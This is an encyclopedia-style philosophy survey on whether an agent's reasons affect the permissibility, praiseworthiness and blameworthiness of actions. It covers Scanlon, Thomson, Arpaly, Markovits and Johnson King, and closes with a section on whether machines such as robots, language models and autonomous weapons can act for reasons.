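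People can also misrepresent their reasons more actively. Suppose a man visits a rich relative and pretends to care about her health so that she will leave him money. His visits would be fine if he were sincere. But on Scanlon's view, his motive matters only because of a more basic requirement not to mislead people or take advantage of their mistakes.

Threats are harder to explain this way. Lillehammer discusses Scanlon's example of an employer who threatens to dismiss an employee unless they have sex with him. The wrongness of the dismissal can't fully explain why the threat is wrong, because the employer may have independent grounds for making the employee redundant, and so could permissibly have dismissed them without saying anything. Scanlon suggests instead that the threat subjects the employee to the employer's control without justification. *Threats and Offers* (2008), a blog post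 on Scanlon's manuscript, points out that threats can change the significance of people's options. In this case, the employee can no longer refuse to have sex without also losing the job.

Lillehammer thinks that this strategy fails for deliberate humiliation. Suppose I truthfully tell your friends that the judges of a talent competition threw you out in disgust. They would have found out eventually, but I tell them only to humiliate you. I haven't threatened or deceived anyone, and you might be so used to my bullying that you no longer mind. Lillehammer thinks you could still say that what I did was wrong because of why I did it, and that no deeper explanation is needed. Scanlon could say that I took advantage of your vulnerability, but this sounds less plausible if you are indifferent to what I say.

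### Discrimination

Discrimination is perhaps the hardest case for Scanlon. Suppose an employer has two equally good applicants and rejects one because of her race. If he had instead tossed a coin, or chosen the other applicant because the two of them grew up in the same town, most people would not think he had wronged her. So his reason for rejecting her seems to make the rejection wrong.

Moreover, advice that mentions the employer's reason does not sound absurd here. If he asked whether he could turn her down, it would be natural to reply, "Yes, but not because of her race." Scanlon might take this to mean that her race is no reason to reject her. This is good advice about how to decide, but it does not yet explain why the rejection was impermissible, if he could have made the same choice by tossing a coin.

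Scanlon says that racial discrimination is a kind of insult, because it expresses the view that someone is inferior or socially unacceptable. He thinks it crucial that many people share this view, so that its targets lose access to important goods and opportunities. *Widespread Discrimination* (2008), another post on the manuscript, uses this point to revise its author's earlier view that discrimination is wrong because it treats people as tokens of a type, which would apply equally to discrimination by eye colour. According to the post, that view left out the greater harm of widespread exclusion. If one eccentric employer rejects people with green eyes, they can easily work elsewhere.

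This explains why racial discrimination is so much worse than most other arbitrary treatment. Lillehammer objects, however, that it does not account for the insult in a single act. There may be nothing wrong with asking to see your papers. But if I ask only because I enjoy showing my power over you, you could reasonably think I wronged you, partly because of my reason, whether or not anyone else does this.

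Scanlon could perhaps treat job applications as another case in which people rely on each other's intentions. People spend time applying because they assume that the employer will consider them fairly, and a prejudiced employer lets them go on assuming so. That would explain why even a single employer with a prejudice about eye colour does something wrong. But it would not explain what is wrong with an employer who announces his prejudice in the advertisement, since he misleads nobody. Scanlon would have to go back to insult and exclusion to explain that case.

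Even if exclusion is the basic harm, the employer's reason still seems to matter, because it makes the rejection part of a pattern of discrimination rather than ordinary bad luck. Scanlon can accept this if the reason matters because of what it expresses or contributes to. His critics think it can matter in its own right.

### Acting for insufficient reasons

Matthew Hanser rejects Scanlon and Thomson's assumption that we can ask whether an option is permissible before we know why anyone would take it. On what he calls the *inferential* account, we assess people's acting for certain reasons, and someone acts impermissibly if and only if the reasons they act for are insufficient to justify what they do. Hanser argues that this account survives several influential objections, but he does not claim to prove that it is better than its rivals.

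A juror who believes that a defendant is guilty only because he dislikes the defendant's face is not justified in believing it, even if there is excellent evidence of guilt. Similarly, Hanser's account implies that an employer who rejects an applicant because of her race acts impermissibly, even if there is a good reason to reject her, for example that somebody else is better qualified.

The account also seems to give a better answer to the pilot. If he is wondering whether to bomb the town in order to terrorise the enemy, he can ask whether the terror would justify killing the children. He can answer this by considering the terror and the deaths, without examining his own motives. If the terror would not justify the killing, he should not act for that reason, though he might still have a sufficient reason to bomb the factory.

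This view has a less comfortable implication for the doctor who is glad to be rid of her patient. If that is her only reason for giving him the drug, she presumably acts impermissibly, although it would also be wrong to leave him in pain. Hanser could say that she should give him the drug for his sake. But Scanlon thinks that questions of permissibility arise only between alternatives we can choose, and that we cannot choose what to see as a reason. If Scanlon is right, the doctor may have no way of acting permissibly.

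Pruss (2020), in *reasons as construals*, reconstructs Scanlon's argument from two premises: we do not choose which reasons we take ourselves to have, and if we act rationally, we act for all the reasons we take ourselves to have for what we do. Pruss suspects that "reasons I take myself to have" means slightly different things in the two premises. In the first, it seems to refer to what we believe counts in favour of acting, and we do not choose our beliefs. But Davidson's example of poisoning Charles suggests that we can believe two considerations favour an action and act on only one. So even if the doctor cannot help seeing that the drug will rid her of a patient she dislikes, it does not follow that she must give it for that reason.

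It is less clear that she can *choose* which reason to act on. Lillehammer asks why someone who finds two aims equally reasonable cannot pick one, and notes that Scanlon seems to allow this in one passage. He also asks why permissibility should depend on choice at all, since Scanlon thinks we can blame people who could not have done otherwise. Scanlon might answer that permissibility is supposed to guide decisions, and that there is little point in forbidding someone to act for a reason if they cannot control whether they do.

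### Intended harm as a weightier reason

Ralph Wedgwood defends double effect without adopting Hanser's change to what we assess. In *Degrees of Double Effect* (Wedgwood 2009), he rejects Thomson's claim that intentions are irrelevant and holds that, other things being equal, it is worse to bring about something bad by carrying out an intention to do so than to bring it about while merely foreseeing it. This view does not lead to any absolute prohibitions.

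To illustrate with invented weights, suppose that ending the war sooner counts 6 in favour of a raid, and that the children's deaths count 5 against it if they are a side effect, as at the factory, but 8 if the pilot intends them, as at the hospital. He may then bomb the factory but not the hospital. If the war were much more terrible, and ending it sooner counted 10, he could bomb either. So Wedgwood can condemn terror bombing in ordinary circumstances without saying that it would be wrong whatever the stakes.

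This avoids the objection that double effect is too rigid, but it leaves the problem about advice. If intending the deaths adds 3 to the case against the raid, it seems that the pilot still has to examine his own intentions to find out what he may do. Wedgwood also has to explain where the extra weight comes from. Scanlon complained that nobody had satisfactorily explained why the difference between intending and foreseeing should matter morally.

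Warren Quinn tried to explain why harming people as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. He thought it is worse to harm people by deliberately involving them in something so that their involvement serves your purposes. The terror bomber needs the children to be there, and the strategic bomber does not. Reibetanz (1998), in *A problem for the doctrine of double effect*, objects that people can do some seemingly permissible things for the same objectionable reasons, so Quinn's explanation would make those actions wrong too. This is a serious problem if bad reasons always make an action wrong. It is less serious for a view like Wedgwood's, on which bad reasons could make an action worse without making it impermissible.

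Another possible explanation is that our intentions guide our actions. If the children move to a shelter, the terror bomber has a reason to change course and follow them, whereas the strategic bomber can carry on to the factory and be glad that they are safe. The pilots therefore differ in how they are disposed to act, not only in how they feel. But Scanlon could reply that this shows only that the terror bomber is more dangerous, and he already accepts that this matters.

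Lillehammer discusses a punitive bomber who kills civilians simply to exterminate them, and finds it plausible that he acts impermissibly even if a strategic bomber could have killed the same people permissibly. To test whether the intention itself matters, we can suppose that the punitive bomber has only one bomb, that his victims cannot move, that he will never fly again, and that nobody else ever learns of his intention. His intention then predicts nothing about what else he will do. Anyone who still thinks he may not drop the bomb, though a strategic bomber in the same plane might have been permitted to, must reject Thomson's claim that intentions are irrelevant to permissibility. Someone who agrees with Thomson can say that the punitive bomber is a far worse man than the strategic bomber, but that whether anyone may bomb the town depends on the factory.

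## When do an agent's reasons earn praise or blame?

In 1785, Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who deals honestly with all his customers, even a child who would never notice if he cheated her. He does so because a reputation for honesty is good for trade. When he gives the child the correct change, he does what he ought to do, but he does not seem to deserve moral credit for it.

His action lacks *moral worth*, which Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, defines as how much moral praise or blame someone deserves for what they did. She distinguishes this from an action's moral desirability, which includes whether it is right and, if it is wrong, how seriously. If two people give the same sum to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other purely because her accountant urged her to, the gifts are equally desirable, but the first donor deserves more praise.

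Someone can think that motives matter a great deal to moral worth without thinking that they ever make an action right or wrong. John Stuart Mill held this view, and Thomson takes a similar view of the doctor who relishes her patient's death.

### Doing right by accident

A common diagnosis is that the shopkeeper does the right thing by accident. He gives the correct change deliberately, but it seems accidental that his action is *right*. His motive may be unreliable, in that he would cheat the child if that were profitable, but this doesn't seem to explain why he deserves no credit. Arpaly imagines a world in which some invisible hand ensures that the pursuit of profit always leads to right actions. The shopkeeper would be perfectly reliable there and still wouldn't deserve credit. She compares him to someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal, and so picks a very good novel for a reason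 that has nothing to do with what makes it good. Similarly, it is right to give the child her change because the money is hers, or something of the sort, and that isn't why the shopkeeper does it.

Singh, in *Moral Worth, Credit, and Non-Accidentality*, describes doing the right thing as a kind of success, and says that whether the success is attributable to the agent is a separate question. For example, if your dart hits the bullseye because someone jogged your arm, you have scored, but you can't take credit for it.

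Markovits (2010) argues in *Acting for the Right Reasons* that an action has moral worth, and so earns the agent credit, if and only if the reasons that motivate the agent coincide with the reasons that morally justify the action.

The shopkeeper cares that the money belongs to the child only because customers talk. He may still seem to pass this test, since he might well have that fact in mind. *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds* (Tal and Tierney 2023) quotes a more exact version of Markovits's thesis that avoids this problem. On this version, right actions have moral worth to the degree that the agent's *noninstrumental* motives coincide with the noninstrumental justifications for acting. The shopkeeper treats the child's claim to her money as a means to profit, so his concern for it doesn't count toward the moral worth of his action.

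Because worth comes in degrees here, a shopkeeper who cared partly about the child and partly about his trade could earn some credit, which seems fair. Arpaly describes a student who has always wanted to study calculus but doubts her ability, and is glad when her degree more or less forces her to take it. She would not have enrolled without the requirement, but it would be unjust to treat her like a classmate who has no interest in the subject.

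Markovits also argues that her account has implausible implications if we combine it with utilitarianism, which she counts against utilitarianism. To see how this could happen, suppose that an action is right because it produces the most happiness. Someone who sits up with a sick friend because the friend is frightened isn't thinking about total happiness, so her kindness would seem to have no worth. A utilitarian might reply that the friend's fear is part of why staying produces the most happiness, and so is among the reasons that make it right. Whether this reply works depends on whether those reasons include the facts that explain why an action produces the most happiness, or only the fact that it does.

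### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is a white boy travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes, like everyone around him, that helping Jim amounts to stealing from Miss Watson, Jim's legal owner. He can't find an excuse for not turning Jim in, so he decides to report him, but when the opportunity comes, he can't go through with it. He concludes that he is weak and might as well give up trying to be good.

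Philosophers call acting against your own best judgement *akrasia*, or weakness of will. Arpaly calls Huck's case "inverse akrasia", because his judgement is wrong and his weakness leads him to do the right thing.

Whether Huck deserves praise depends on what held him back. Jonathan Bennett takes him to be merely soft-hearted, a boy who can't bear to see a man in chains. Arpaly agrees that Huck would earn no credit if something like our weakness for animals with big eyes had stopped him. But she prefers a reading on which Huck, while on the raft, constantly notices that he and Jim speak the same way, know the same things and share the same superstitions. Huck never concludes that Jim is his equal, but he increasingly treats him as a friend, and at one point finds himself apologising to him, which would be unthinkable if Huck saw Jim as his society does. He balks at turning Jim in largely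 because he has come to see Jim as a person, and Jim's being a person is also what makes it right to help him. So Huck's motivating reason is the same reason that justifies his action, although he doesn't know that it is a good reason or that he is acting on it.

Huck could treat Jim's humanity as a reason even if he would deny that it was one. Raz requires people to see a fact as a reason for it to be their reason, but he thinks even a young child can see a promise that way. Arpaly points out that the reverse is familiar, since some people hold liberal opinions about race but still cross the road when they see someone of a different race coming.

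Acting for the right reason may not be enough to earn much praise. Joseph Goebbels's diaries show that he sometimes felt compassion for the victims of the Nazi regime, but he regarded this compassion as weakness of will and easily overcame it. Arpaly imagines that one evening he is too tired to resist it, and lets a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany for the same sort of reason that moved Huck. We would hardly admire him for it. Arpaly's explanation is that, other things being equal, the stronger the moral concern that leads people to act, the more praiseworthy they are. By moral concern she means concern for what actually matters morally, whatever the agent thinks matters. Huck's concern for Jim was strong enough to overcome everything he had learned about right and wrong, while Goebbels's concern could move him to act only when he was exhausted.

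### Caring about what is right

Followers of Kant draw the opposite conclusion about Huck. Paulina Sliwa holds that a right action has moral worth if and only if the agent does it out of concern for doing what is right and knows that it is right. Zoë Johnson King drops the knowledge requirement. She holds that an action has moral worth if and only if the agent deliberately does the right thing, which an agent can do while believing, but not knowing, that the action is right. Huck's action lacks moral worth on both accounts because he thinks he is doing wrong.

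Tal and Tierney illustrate the case for these views with a professor who gives her students extensions during a pandemic. She cares about the students' well-being but thinks she is acting wrongly, because university policy forbids extensions. Barbara Herman noticed that this kind of motive can easily lead people to act wrongly. For example, someone who simply wants to help might help a man carry a heavy painting that he is stealing. If kindness could just as well have led the professor to do something wrong, it looks like luck that it led her to do the right thing.

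Johnson King (2018) argues in *Trying to Act Rightly* that we deserve praise for acting rightly only if we were trying to act rightly. On her account, people who try to act rightly want to do the right thing for its own sake, work out what it is, and then do it because it is right.

Suppose someone who has never seen darts played aims at the small red circle in the middle of the board and hits it. He deserves credit for hitting the circle, but Johnson King would presumably say he deserves none for scoring fifty, since he wasn't trying to score. Arpaly could reply that scoring fifty consists in hitting the circle, so the only element of luck in his success is his ignorance of the rules.

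Arpaly and Johnson King may disagree less about Huck than this suggests. According to Tal and Tierney, Johnson King accepts that a person with stronger moral concern is more praiseworthy overall, but thinks we should direct the extra praise at that person's character, not at their acting rightly. She can therefore admire Huck's feeling for Jim as much as Arpaly does, while denying that he gets credit for having done the right thing.

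Arpaly also has a counterexample to the Kantian view. Ron believes that it is generally fine to kill people but very wrong to kill a fellow Jew. He would like to kill Tamara, but he refrains because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. He tries to do the right thing and succeeds, but he doesn't seem to deserve praise for it.

Sliwa can say that Ron does not *know* that he ought to spare Tamara, because he infers it from a racist falsehood. Johnson King doesn't require knowledge, so she can't give this answer. She thinks we should judge the motives, actions and beliefs of well-meaning but mistaken people separately, so she could give Ron some credit for wanting to do right while condemning what he believes. But on her account his sparing Tamara still seems to have moral worth, which is hard to accept.

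Sinhababu (2024), in *Moral Worth in Gettier Cases*, challenges the knowledge requirement with a case in which two people each text a wise rabbi a moral question. One gets her answer from the rabbi, while the other gets the same answer from a thief who has stolen the rabbi's phone and happens to get it right. Only the first comes to know what is right, but if both then do the right thing, they seem to deserve the same praise. Sinhababu concludes that a justified true belief confers just as much moral worth as knowledge. Requiring justified true belief would still rule out praise for Ron if his racist belief is unjustified, as it presumably is.

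The nurse with the stopped clock is in a similar position, except that he doesn't know the time. J. J. Cunningham thinks a morally worthy action requires knowing the particular reason that makes it right, so on his view the nurse would get no credit for giving the drug on time. But if the two people with the rabbi's number deserve the same praise, it is hard to see why a careful nurse should lose his praise because of a broken clock.

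### How much luck is too much?

Defenders of Markovits's thesis can reply that helping the man with the painting would have been wrong, so the example doesn't bear on the worth of helping someone who isn't a thief. A woman might pull a stranger out of a river because he is drowning, even though she would have hurried past if her boss had phoned a minute earlier. That may lower our opinion of her, but it seems odd to deny her credit for the rescue because of a call she never received.

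Isserow (2019), in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, argues that this reply has a drawback. We want to say that praiseworthy actions are never accidentally right, and also that the worth of what someone did doesn't depend on what she would have done in other circumstances. But to say that something was no accident is to say that it would still have happened if things had been somewhat different, so we can't fully accept both ideas. Isserow thinks this is as much a problem for Kantians as for their rivals. For example, someone who wants above all to do what is right, and who helps a fugitive for that reason, might have had Huck's beliefs if she had grown up in Huck's town. She would then have turned the fugitive in with a clear conscience.

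Several philosophers have tried to make the right-reasons view more robust. Fearnley argues that anyone who accepts it has strong reasons to adopt a version that appeals to counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened otherwise. Coates (2021), in *Moral Worth and Accidentally Right Actions*, appeals instead to conditional reasons. In the painting example, this might mean that a man's struggling with a load is a reason to help him only if he isn't stealing it. A helper who treats it that way would put her end down if the alarm went off, so it is less of an accident that she helps honest people. This seems to describe most kind people quite well, but it also requires them to be sensitive to much more than someone's need for help, and it isn't obvious where to stop adding conditions.

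### One thought too many

Bernard Williams considered a man who can save only one of several people in danger and saves his wife. If his motive was the thought that she was his wife *and* that it is permissible in such situations to save one's wife, Williams said, he had "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that the thought of her would be enough to move him.

Michael Smith made a related charge against people who care about rightness as such. Good people, he wrote in 1994, care directly about honesty, justice and the welfare of their friends, and being moved only by the thought of doing right is a fetish. The worry is that someone who gives to famine relief only to act rightly treats the hungry people as secondary. *One Desire Too Many* notes that many philosophers think such desires are inconsistent with moral worth, but its conclusion sketches a position that preserves the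 best insights of both sides.

Johnson King replies that the features that make actions right are not basic either. A policy might be right because it is fair, and fair because it shares out burdens on reasonable grounds. Something else in turn makes those grounds reasonable. Rightness is at the top of this hierarchy, and she sees nothing special about the level just below it. So if we may care about fairness without first caring about what makes things fair, it seems we may also care about rightness without first caring about what makes actions right.

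This is a good reply to anyone who admires a protester for wanting justice but not for wanting to do what is right. It is less convincing as a reply to Williams. The husband shouldn't be thinking about fairness either, so the example may count against concern for anything more general than his wife. We could say that he should save her for her own sake, and that his concern for doing right should stay in the background and stop him only if he is about to do something wrong. That is an attractive picture of a decent person, but if Sliwa accepts it, she has to explain how a concern that stays in the background can still motivate the rescue, as her view requires.

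In other cases, wanting to do the right thing is hardly a fetish. Johnson King mentions people in fraught situations who badly want to do the right thing but don't know what it is. A doctor with one dose of a drug and two patients may care about both equally, so her concern for them doesn't settle which one to treat.

### Blame and quality of will

People can also do the *wrong* thing by accident. P. F. Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) is the classic account of why this matters. If someone treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt just as much as if he did it out of contempt, but in the second case you have his contempt to resent. Strawson argued that resentment, gratitude and similar attitudes are responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show in their actions. Philosophers call this their *quality of will*.

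Excuses such as "he didn't know" or "someone pushed him" leave the injury as bad as it was. They show that it did not express ill will or indifference. Strawson contrasted them with pleas such as "he's only a child", which suggest that we should not hold these attitudes towards the person in the ordinary way at all. (Those pleas concern what someone is capable of, not what he did on this occasion.)

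Arpaly's theory of blame is of this kind. In her example, Jeanne is rude to Joseph and hurts his feelings. If Jeanne comes from a place where people say "shut up" all the time, and she has never met anyone who minds, she hurt him by accident. If she wanted to let off steam after a long day and didn't care how he would take it, she failed to respond to a reason that should have moved her, and she is to blame. If she enjoys hurting people, she is even more to blame, because his pain was what attracted her.

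Now suppose a host serves his guests a cake from a baker he trusts. Somebody has poisoned it, and he has no reason to suspect this. His guests fall ill. The poison was a powerful reason not to serve the cake, so relative to all the facts he ought not to have served it. But his failure to respond to that reason does not show that he cared too little about his guests, since he did not know about it and had no reason to check. What moved him was the thought that they would enjoy the cake, which showed good will. He ought to call an ambulance, and he will probably feel dreadful, but it would be a mistake to resent him. (A perspectivist about "ought" might add that he needs no excuse, because he did nothing wrong.)

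If the cake smelled odd and he had just seen a furious neighbour leaving the kitchen, a sincere belief that it was safe would excuse him much less. He could have kept that belief only by not bothering to think about his guests' safety, so it would be evidence of indifference. Tal and Tierney make the same point about a driver who knowingly drives around with faulty brakes and hits a pedestrian. It is no accident that he hit someone, even though he didn't mean to.

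So a reasonable false belief excuses because indifference does not explain it. A harder case is an *unreasonable* belief that indifference doesn't explain either. After three nights up with a sick baby, the host might mistake rat poison for icing sugar. He was careless, but he may love his guests. Excusing him seems lenient, but saying that someone who cared enough would have read the label twice may be unfair to a man who could barely see it. Arpaly admits that failing to notice and failing to care are hard to tell apart and often go together.

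Ignorance can also make an agent blameworthy when his act is harmless. A host who serves a harmless cake believing it is poisoned does not harm his guests, but they have every reason to resent him if they find out. The same is true of Alfred, who gave his wife a cure believing it was poison.

Arpaly thinks that the more moral concern it would have taken to do the right thing, the less blame someone deserves for failing to do it. That is why stress can excuse minor wrongs. It may also explain our reluctance to blame people who did not hide Jews from the Nazis. Even if morality required them to hide Jews, doing so took such rare moral concern that failing to do it shows hardly any indifference.

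### Does moral ignorance excuse?

Unlike the host, who was wrong about a cake, some people who do terrible things are wrong about morality. If Huck deserves credit despite his false moral beliefs, it seems that false moral beliefs shouldn't protect anyone from blame, and Arpaly accepts this. Someone who devotes himself to an evil cause does not redeem himself by thinking it good. But she warns that people often misunderstand the causes they join. Klaus Mann's character Hans Miklas joins the Nazi party early on, largely because he wants social justice and hates corruption. When injustice and corruption get worse after the party takes power, he denounces the party in public, knowing that this will destroy him. Miklas is also far too ready to believe antisemitic propaganda, so his motives are both good and bad.

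Blame creates a difficulty for Johnson King too. She thinks praise for acting rightly requires trying to act rightly, but nobody thinks blame for acting wrongly requires trying to act wrongly. The driver with the faulty brakes, for example, was only trying to get to work. Johnson King therefore has to explain why people must think about rightness to earn praise if wrongdoers can be to blame without thinking about wrongness at all.

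She could answer that success and failure differ in this respect. You get credit for a bullseye only if you aimed at it, but if you throw carelessly and hit a bystander, you are to blame whatever you were aiming at. This seems right about darts, but it does not settle whether aiming to help Jim counts as aiming at the right target.

Tal and Tierney use wrong actions to argue that both sides are too restrictive. They think an action's blameworthiness can depend both on motives that concern its wrongness and on motives that concern the features that make it wrong. If two people spread the same vicious rumour to hurt someone, and one of them also relishes doing wrong, she seems worse. If worth and blameworthiness are symmetrical, then wanting to help people and wanting to do right can each add to the worth of a good deed. They cite Susan Wolf's suggestion that our intuitions about blame are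 better developed than those about praise, because undeserved blame is an injustice and undeserved praise is usually harmless. That is a reason to start with blame, though the darts example suggests that the symmetry may be imperfect.

### What a judge needs to know

We can't judge Huck knowing only that he didn't turn Jim in, and what else we need to know depends on which view is correct. If Markovits is right, we need to know what made it right to protect Jim and which considerations moved Huck for their own sake. Huck's moral beliefs would then matter only as evidence of his motives. If degrees of concern matter too, we also need to know how much it would have taken to stop him.

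For Arpaly, a long record of good conduct is only a clue to this. A teacher who hasn't missed a class in twenty-six years is probably devoted to his students, but not if he would have been just as punctual managing child workers in an unsafe fireworks factory. What people notice and what upsets them are also clues.

On Johnson King's view, we must find out whether Huck believed he was doing right and acted for that reason before we can decide whether he deserves praise. On Sliwa's view, we must also ask how he came to believe it, since he might have got the right answer from an unreliable source. To decide whether someone deserves blame, we need to know what they believed about the facts and whether they would have known better if they had cared more.

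These views also differ in how much weight the judge should give to Huck's own account. If she asked him why he let Jim go, he would say that he was too weak to do the right thing. On Johnson King's view, that answer, if honest, more or less settles that he gets no credit for acting rightly. If Arpaly's reading is correct, Huck is honest but mistaken, and the judge will learn more about his reasons from the way he apologised to Jim.

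## Can an artificial agent act for a reason?

Huck Finn acts for a good reason without knowing that it is one, but he is at least the kind of being that acts for reasons. We can't take this for granted with a machine. It helps to ask four questions about it separately:

1. Are there reasons *for* it to do something?
2. Are there reasons *why* it did what it did?
3. Did it act for a reason?
4. Is it answerable for what it did?

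The first three are about normative, explanatory and motivating reasons. An agent is answerable for an action if others can fairly demand a justification from it and blame it if it has none.

A smoke detector goes off when smoke drifts in from the kitchen. A delivery robot stops on the pavement because a child has run in front of it. A woman asks a language model, a program trained on a vast amount of human writing to produce text, for a cake recipe and mentions that one of her guests is allergic to nuts. The model suggests a cake without nuts.

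### Reasons for a smoke detector

In *Reasons for Non-Agents*, Watkins (2025) thinks there can be normative reasons for things that aren't agents. For example, there are reasons for smoke detectors to sound when there is smoke, and for Venus flytraps to close around their prey. Watkins calls the opposing view, that there can be normative reasons only for agents, the standard picture.

We do sometimes talk this way. If the detector stays silent in a smoky kitchen, we say it should have gone off, and if asked why, we mention the smoke. A defender of the standard picture could say that the smoke is really a reason for the people in the house to get out, and that they have a reason to want a detector that warns them. This resembles the reply that Nate's surprise party is a reason for his friend to send him home, not for Nate to go. This defense works less well for the flytrap, since nobody has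 to care whether the plant eats. The "should" there seems to come from what the trap is for.

One might worry that this makes reasons too easy to come by, since there would presumably also be reasons for a virus to infect us. Watkins could accept that there are such reasons and add that they are not reasons for *us* to help the virus.

Watkins thinks the examples are especially a problem for theories that explain reasons by the standards of good practical reasoning, such as those of Logins and Paakkunainen. A smoke detector does not reason, so the smoke can't be a premise in any good reasoning by the detector. The examples also seem to be a problem for Raz's nexus, because a detector can't recognise smoke as a reason. Raz could say that he was describing only reasons for agents, but he would then have to explain what these have in common with the detector's reasons.

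Joris Graff's doctoral dissertation at Utrecht University is more sceptical. In *Decision-makers without Reasons* (2026), Graff argues that none of the main accounts of reasons can convincingly answer whether AI systems have *moral* reasons. Graff proposes an account inspired by Wittgenstein, on which neither existing systems nor those we can foresee have moral reasons, because they do not share our "form of life". (Wittgenstein used this phrase for something like the shared activities and reactions that give our words their sense.)

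Graff and Watkins may not disagree. Perhaps there is a reason for the delivery robot to stop for the child, just as there is a reason for the detector to sound, but it is not a moral reason *for the robot*. Either way, the danger to the child gives the company that owns the robot a moral reason to make sure it stops.

It is much easier to agree that there are reasons why machines do what they do. Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, calls a robot's programming the "structuring" cause of its behaviour and its surroundings the "triggering" cause. The detector sounded because the manufacturer built it to sound when particles enter it, and particles from the toast did. With the language model, the triggering cause is the request and the structuring cause is the training. There may be no written rule about nuts, so the structuring cause is harder to describe, but it still exists.

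Sandis separates reasons why something happened from reasons for which someone acted. If he misses a lecture because he overslept, his oversleeping, like Angie's forgetting, explains why he missed it but isn't a consideration he acted on. It would be one if he went to the doctor because he kept oversleeping. So the question of whether robots act for reasons is whether they can act in the light of considerations that they take to favour what they do.

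The smoke detector shows why this is a further question. If Watkins is right, the smoke both favours sounding the alarm and explains why the detector sounded. But the detector did not sound for that reason, because it was not aware of the smoke as something that favoured an alarm. The smoke affects the detector as low air pressure affects Raz in the mountains. The detector's designers recognised that smoke is a reason to raise the alarm and acted on that reason when they designed it.

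The delivery robot is a less clear case. Suppose its software predicts where the child will be, compares several paths and rejects those that would hit her. The danger to the child then affects the robot's choice among alternatives, which is roughly what reasons do in deliberation. The language model can also discuss allergies and write that it left out the nuts because of the guest, though whether we should believe such statements is a separate question. Philosophers disagree about whether any of this could amount to acting for a reason.

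### Killing for the right reasons

One influential argument that an artificial agent could not act for a reason comes from the debate about weapons that choose their own targets. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, raise two objections to using them. The first is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules, so engineers can't program it. The second is that even if machines came to make moral decisions as well as soldiers do, it would still be wrong to deploy the weapons, because they could not decide matters of life and death for the right reasons.

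The second objection depends on what it takes to treat something as a reason. Scanlon thinks it is basically having an attitude much like the belief that the thing counts in favour of acting. Mark Schroeder thinks it is finding the thing salient when you think about the action. Purves and colleagues say that AI can do neither.

One argument against autonomous weapons compares them to a sociopathic soldier who cannot appreciate moral reasons. Even if he killed only people he was permitted to kill, we would probably be uneasy about sending him to war. A few sociopaths will get into any army, but it would be much worse for a government to recruit them in large numbers as a matter of policy, and on this view a government that deploys autonomous weapons is doing something similar.

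Purves and colleagues regard this as a pro tanto objection, so it might be right to use the weapons anyway if they made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. They also accept a strange consequence of the objection. Suppose engineers design a landmine that can tell soldiers from civilians. This is an improvement on an ordinary landmine, which kills whoever steps on it. But the new landmine chooses whom to kill without the right reasons, so the objection applies to it but not to the ordinary one.

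Someone could grant that autonomous weapons can't act for reasons and still see nothing wrong with using them. Purves and colleagues say we can restate their objection in terms of Markovits's account of moral worth, as the claim that these weapons can't perform morally worthy actions. But smoke detectors can't either, and we don't object to using them. Thomson would presumably say that whether an army may destroy a target depends on the target and on who is nearby, not on the pilot's motives, and the same would seem to apply to a plane without a pilot. So the objection needs the further claim that when someone decides to kill a person, it matters in itself that they do so for the right reasons.

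*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) challenges the comparison with soldiers instead. Soldiers do not always act for the right reasons, and some act for terrible ones. The paper argues that it is better to use weapons that can't act for the wrong reason than troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. Another reply, *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, says there is very good reason to think the in-principle argument is unsound.

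The comparison with the sociopath does not establish that a machine can't take anything as a reason, because he can presumably act for reasons of some kind, such as wanting to avoid a court martial. At most, the comparison shows that we would be uneasy about these weapons *if* they were like him.

### Moral zombies

Carissa Véliz's *Moral zombies* (2021) explains more fully what machines might lack. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being but has no conscious experience. It cries at sad films without feeling sad. Véliz asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent, and treats algorithms as zombies of a limited kind because they do some of the things people do but feel nothing.

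Véliz imagines a robot that offers to help when it sees someone carrying something heavy. It comes across a woman struggling with her groceries. Véliz says the woman's difficulty is only an instruction to the robot, not a reason for it to help. The robot has no desire to relieve her and no idea what sore arms feel like.

Véliz argues that algorithms can't act for moral reasons because they do not feel. An agent can act for a moral reason only if it values something, such as the woman's comfort, and only a being that can feel can value anything. An algorithm might have a list of "values" with a numerical weight for each, but Véliz would not count this as valuing.

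Véliz says there isn't enough evidence to think that algorithms have feelings, though she can't prove that they lack them, just as she can't prove it of rocks. She thinks people can respond to a kind of pain they have never felt, because they know what pain is like. Someone who has never given birth, for example, can want to relieve a woman in labour. But suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. If the zombie has never felt any pain, Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason when it moves.

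Véliz also argues that we can't persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons; we can only program it differently. This fits the algorithms she discusses, which sort job applications or play chess, better than it fits today's language models. If you tell a model that marzipan contains almonds, it may well change the recipe without being reprogrammed. Véliz could reply that your remark is just another input, and that no argument would lead the model to give up the goals it got from training. But many people never give up their basic goals because of an argument either, and we still think they can be persuaded of other things.

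Her main argument does not depend on this, because she would deny that a zombie valued anything even though it would change its mind in conversation as often as we do.

### Agency without feeling

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) imagines that we are trying to build a robot that is a moral agent, and that we can give it any capacity except consciousness. She thinks we could succeed, and argues that four capacities moral agency seems to require (action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding) are all possible without consciousness. This does not commit her to saying that any existing system has these capacities.

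Semler starts from a causal view of action like Davidson's, and argues that the beliefs, desires and intentions behind an action need not involve any feeling. For example, Kaitlyn takes her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but believing this doesn't feel like anything to her. Desires are harder, because wanting something often does involve a feeling. But Thea can want a pen to write on the whiteboard without feeling anything. Semler thinks we can identify her desire by how it combines with her beliefs to lead her to find a pen.

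An artificial system might be able to use moral concepts without having feelings. It is hard to think about cruelty without the concept of pain, but we apply that concept to other people without feeling what they feel. A system could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. Semler thinks this would be enough for it to know its obligations.

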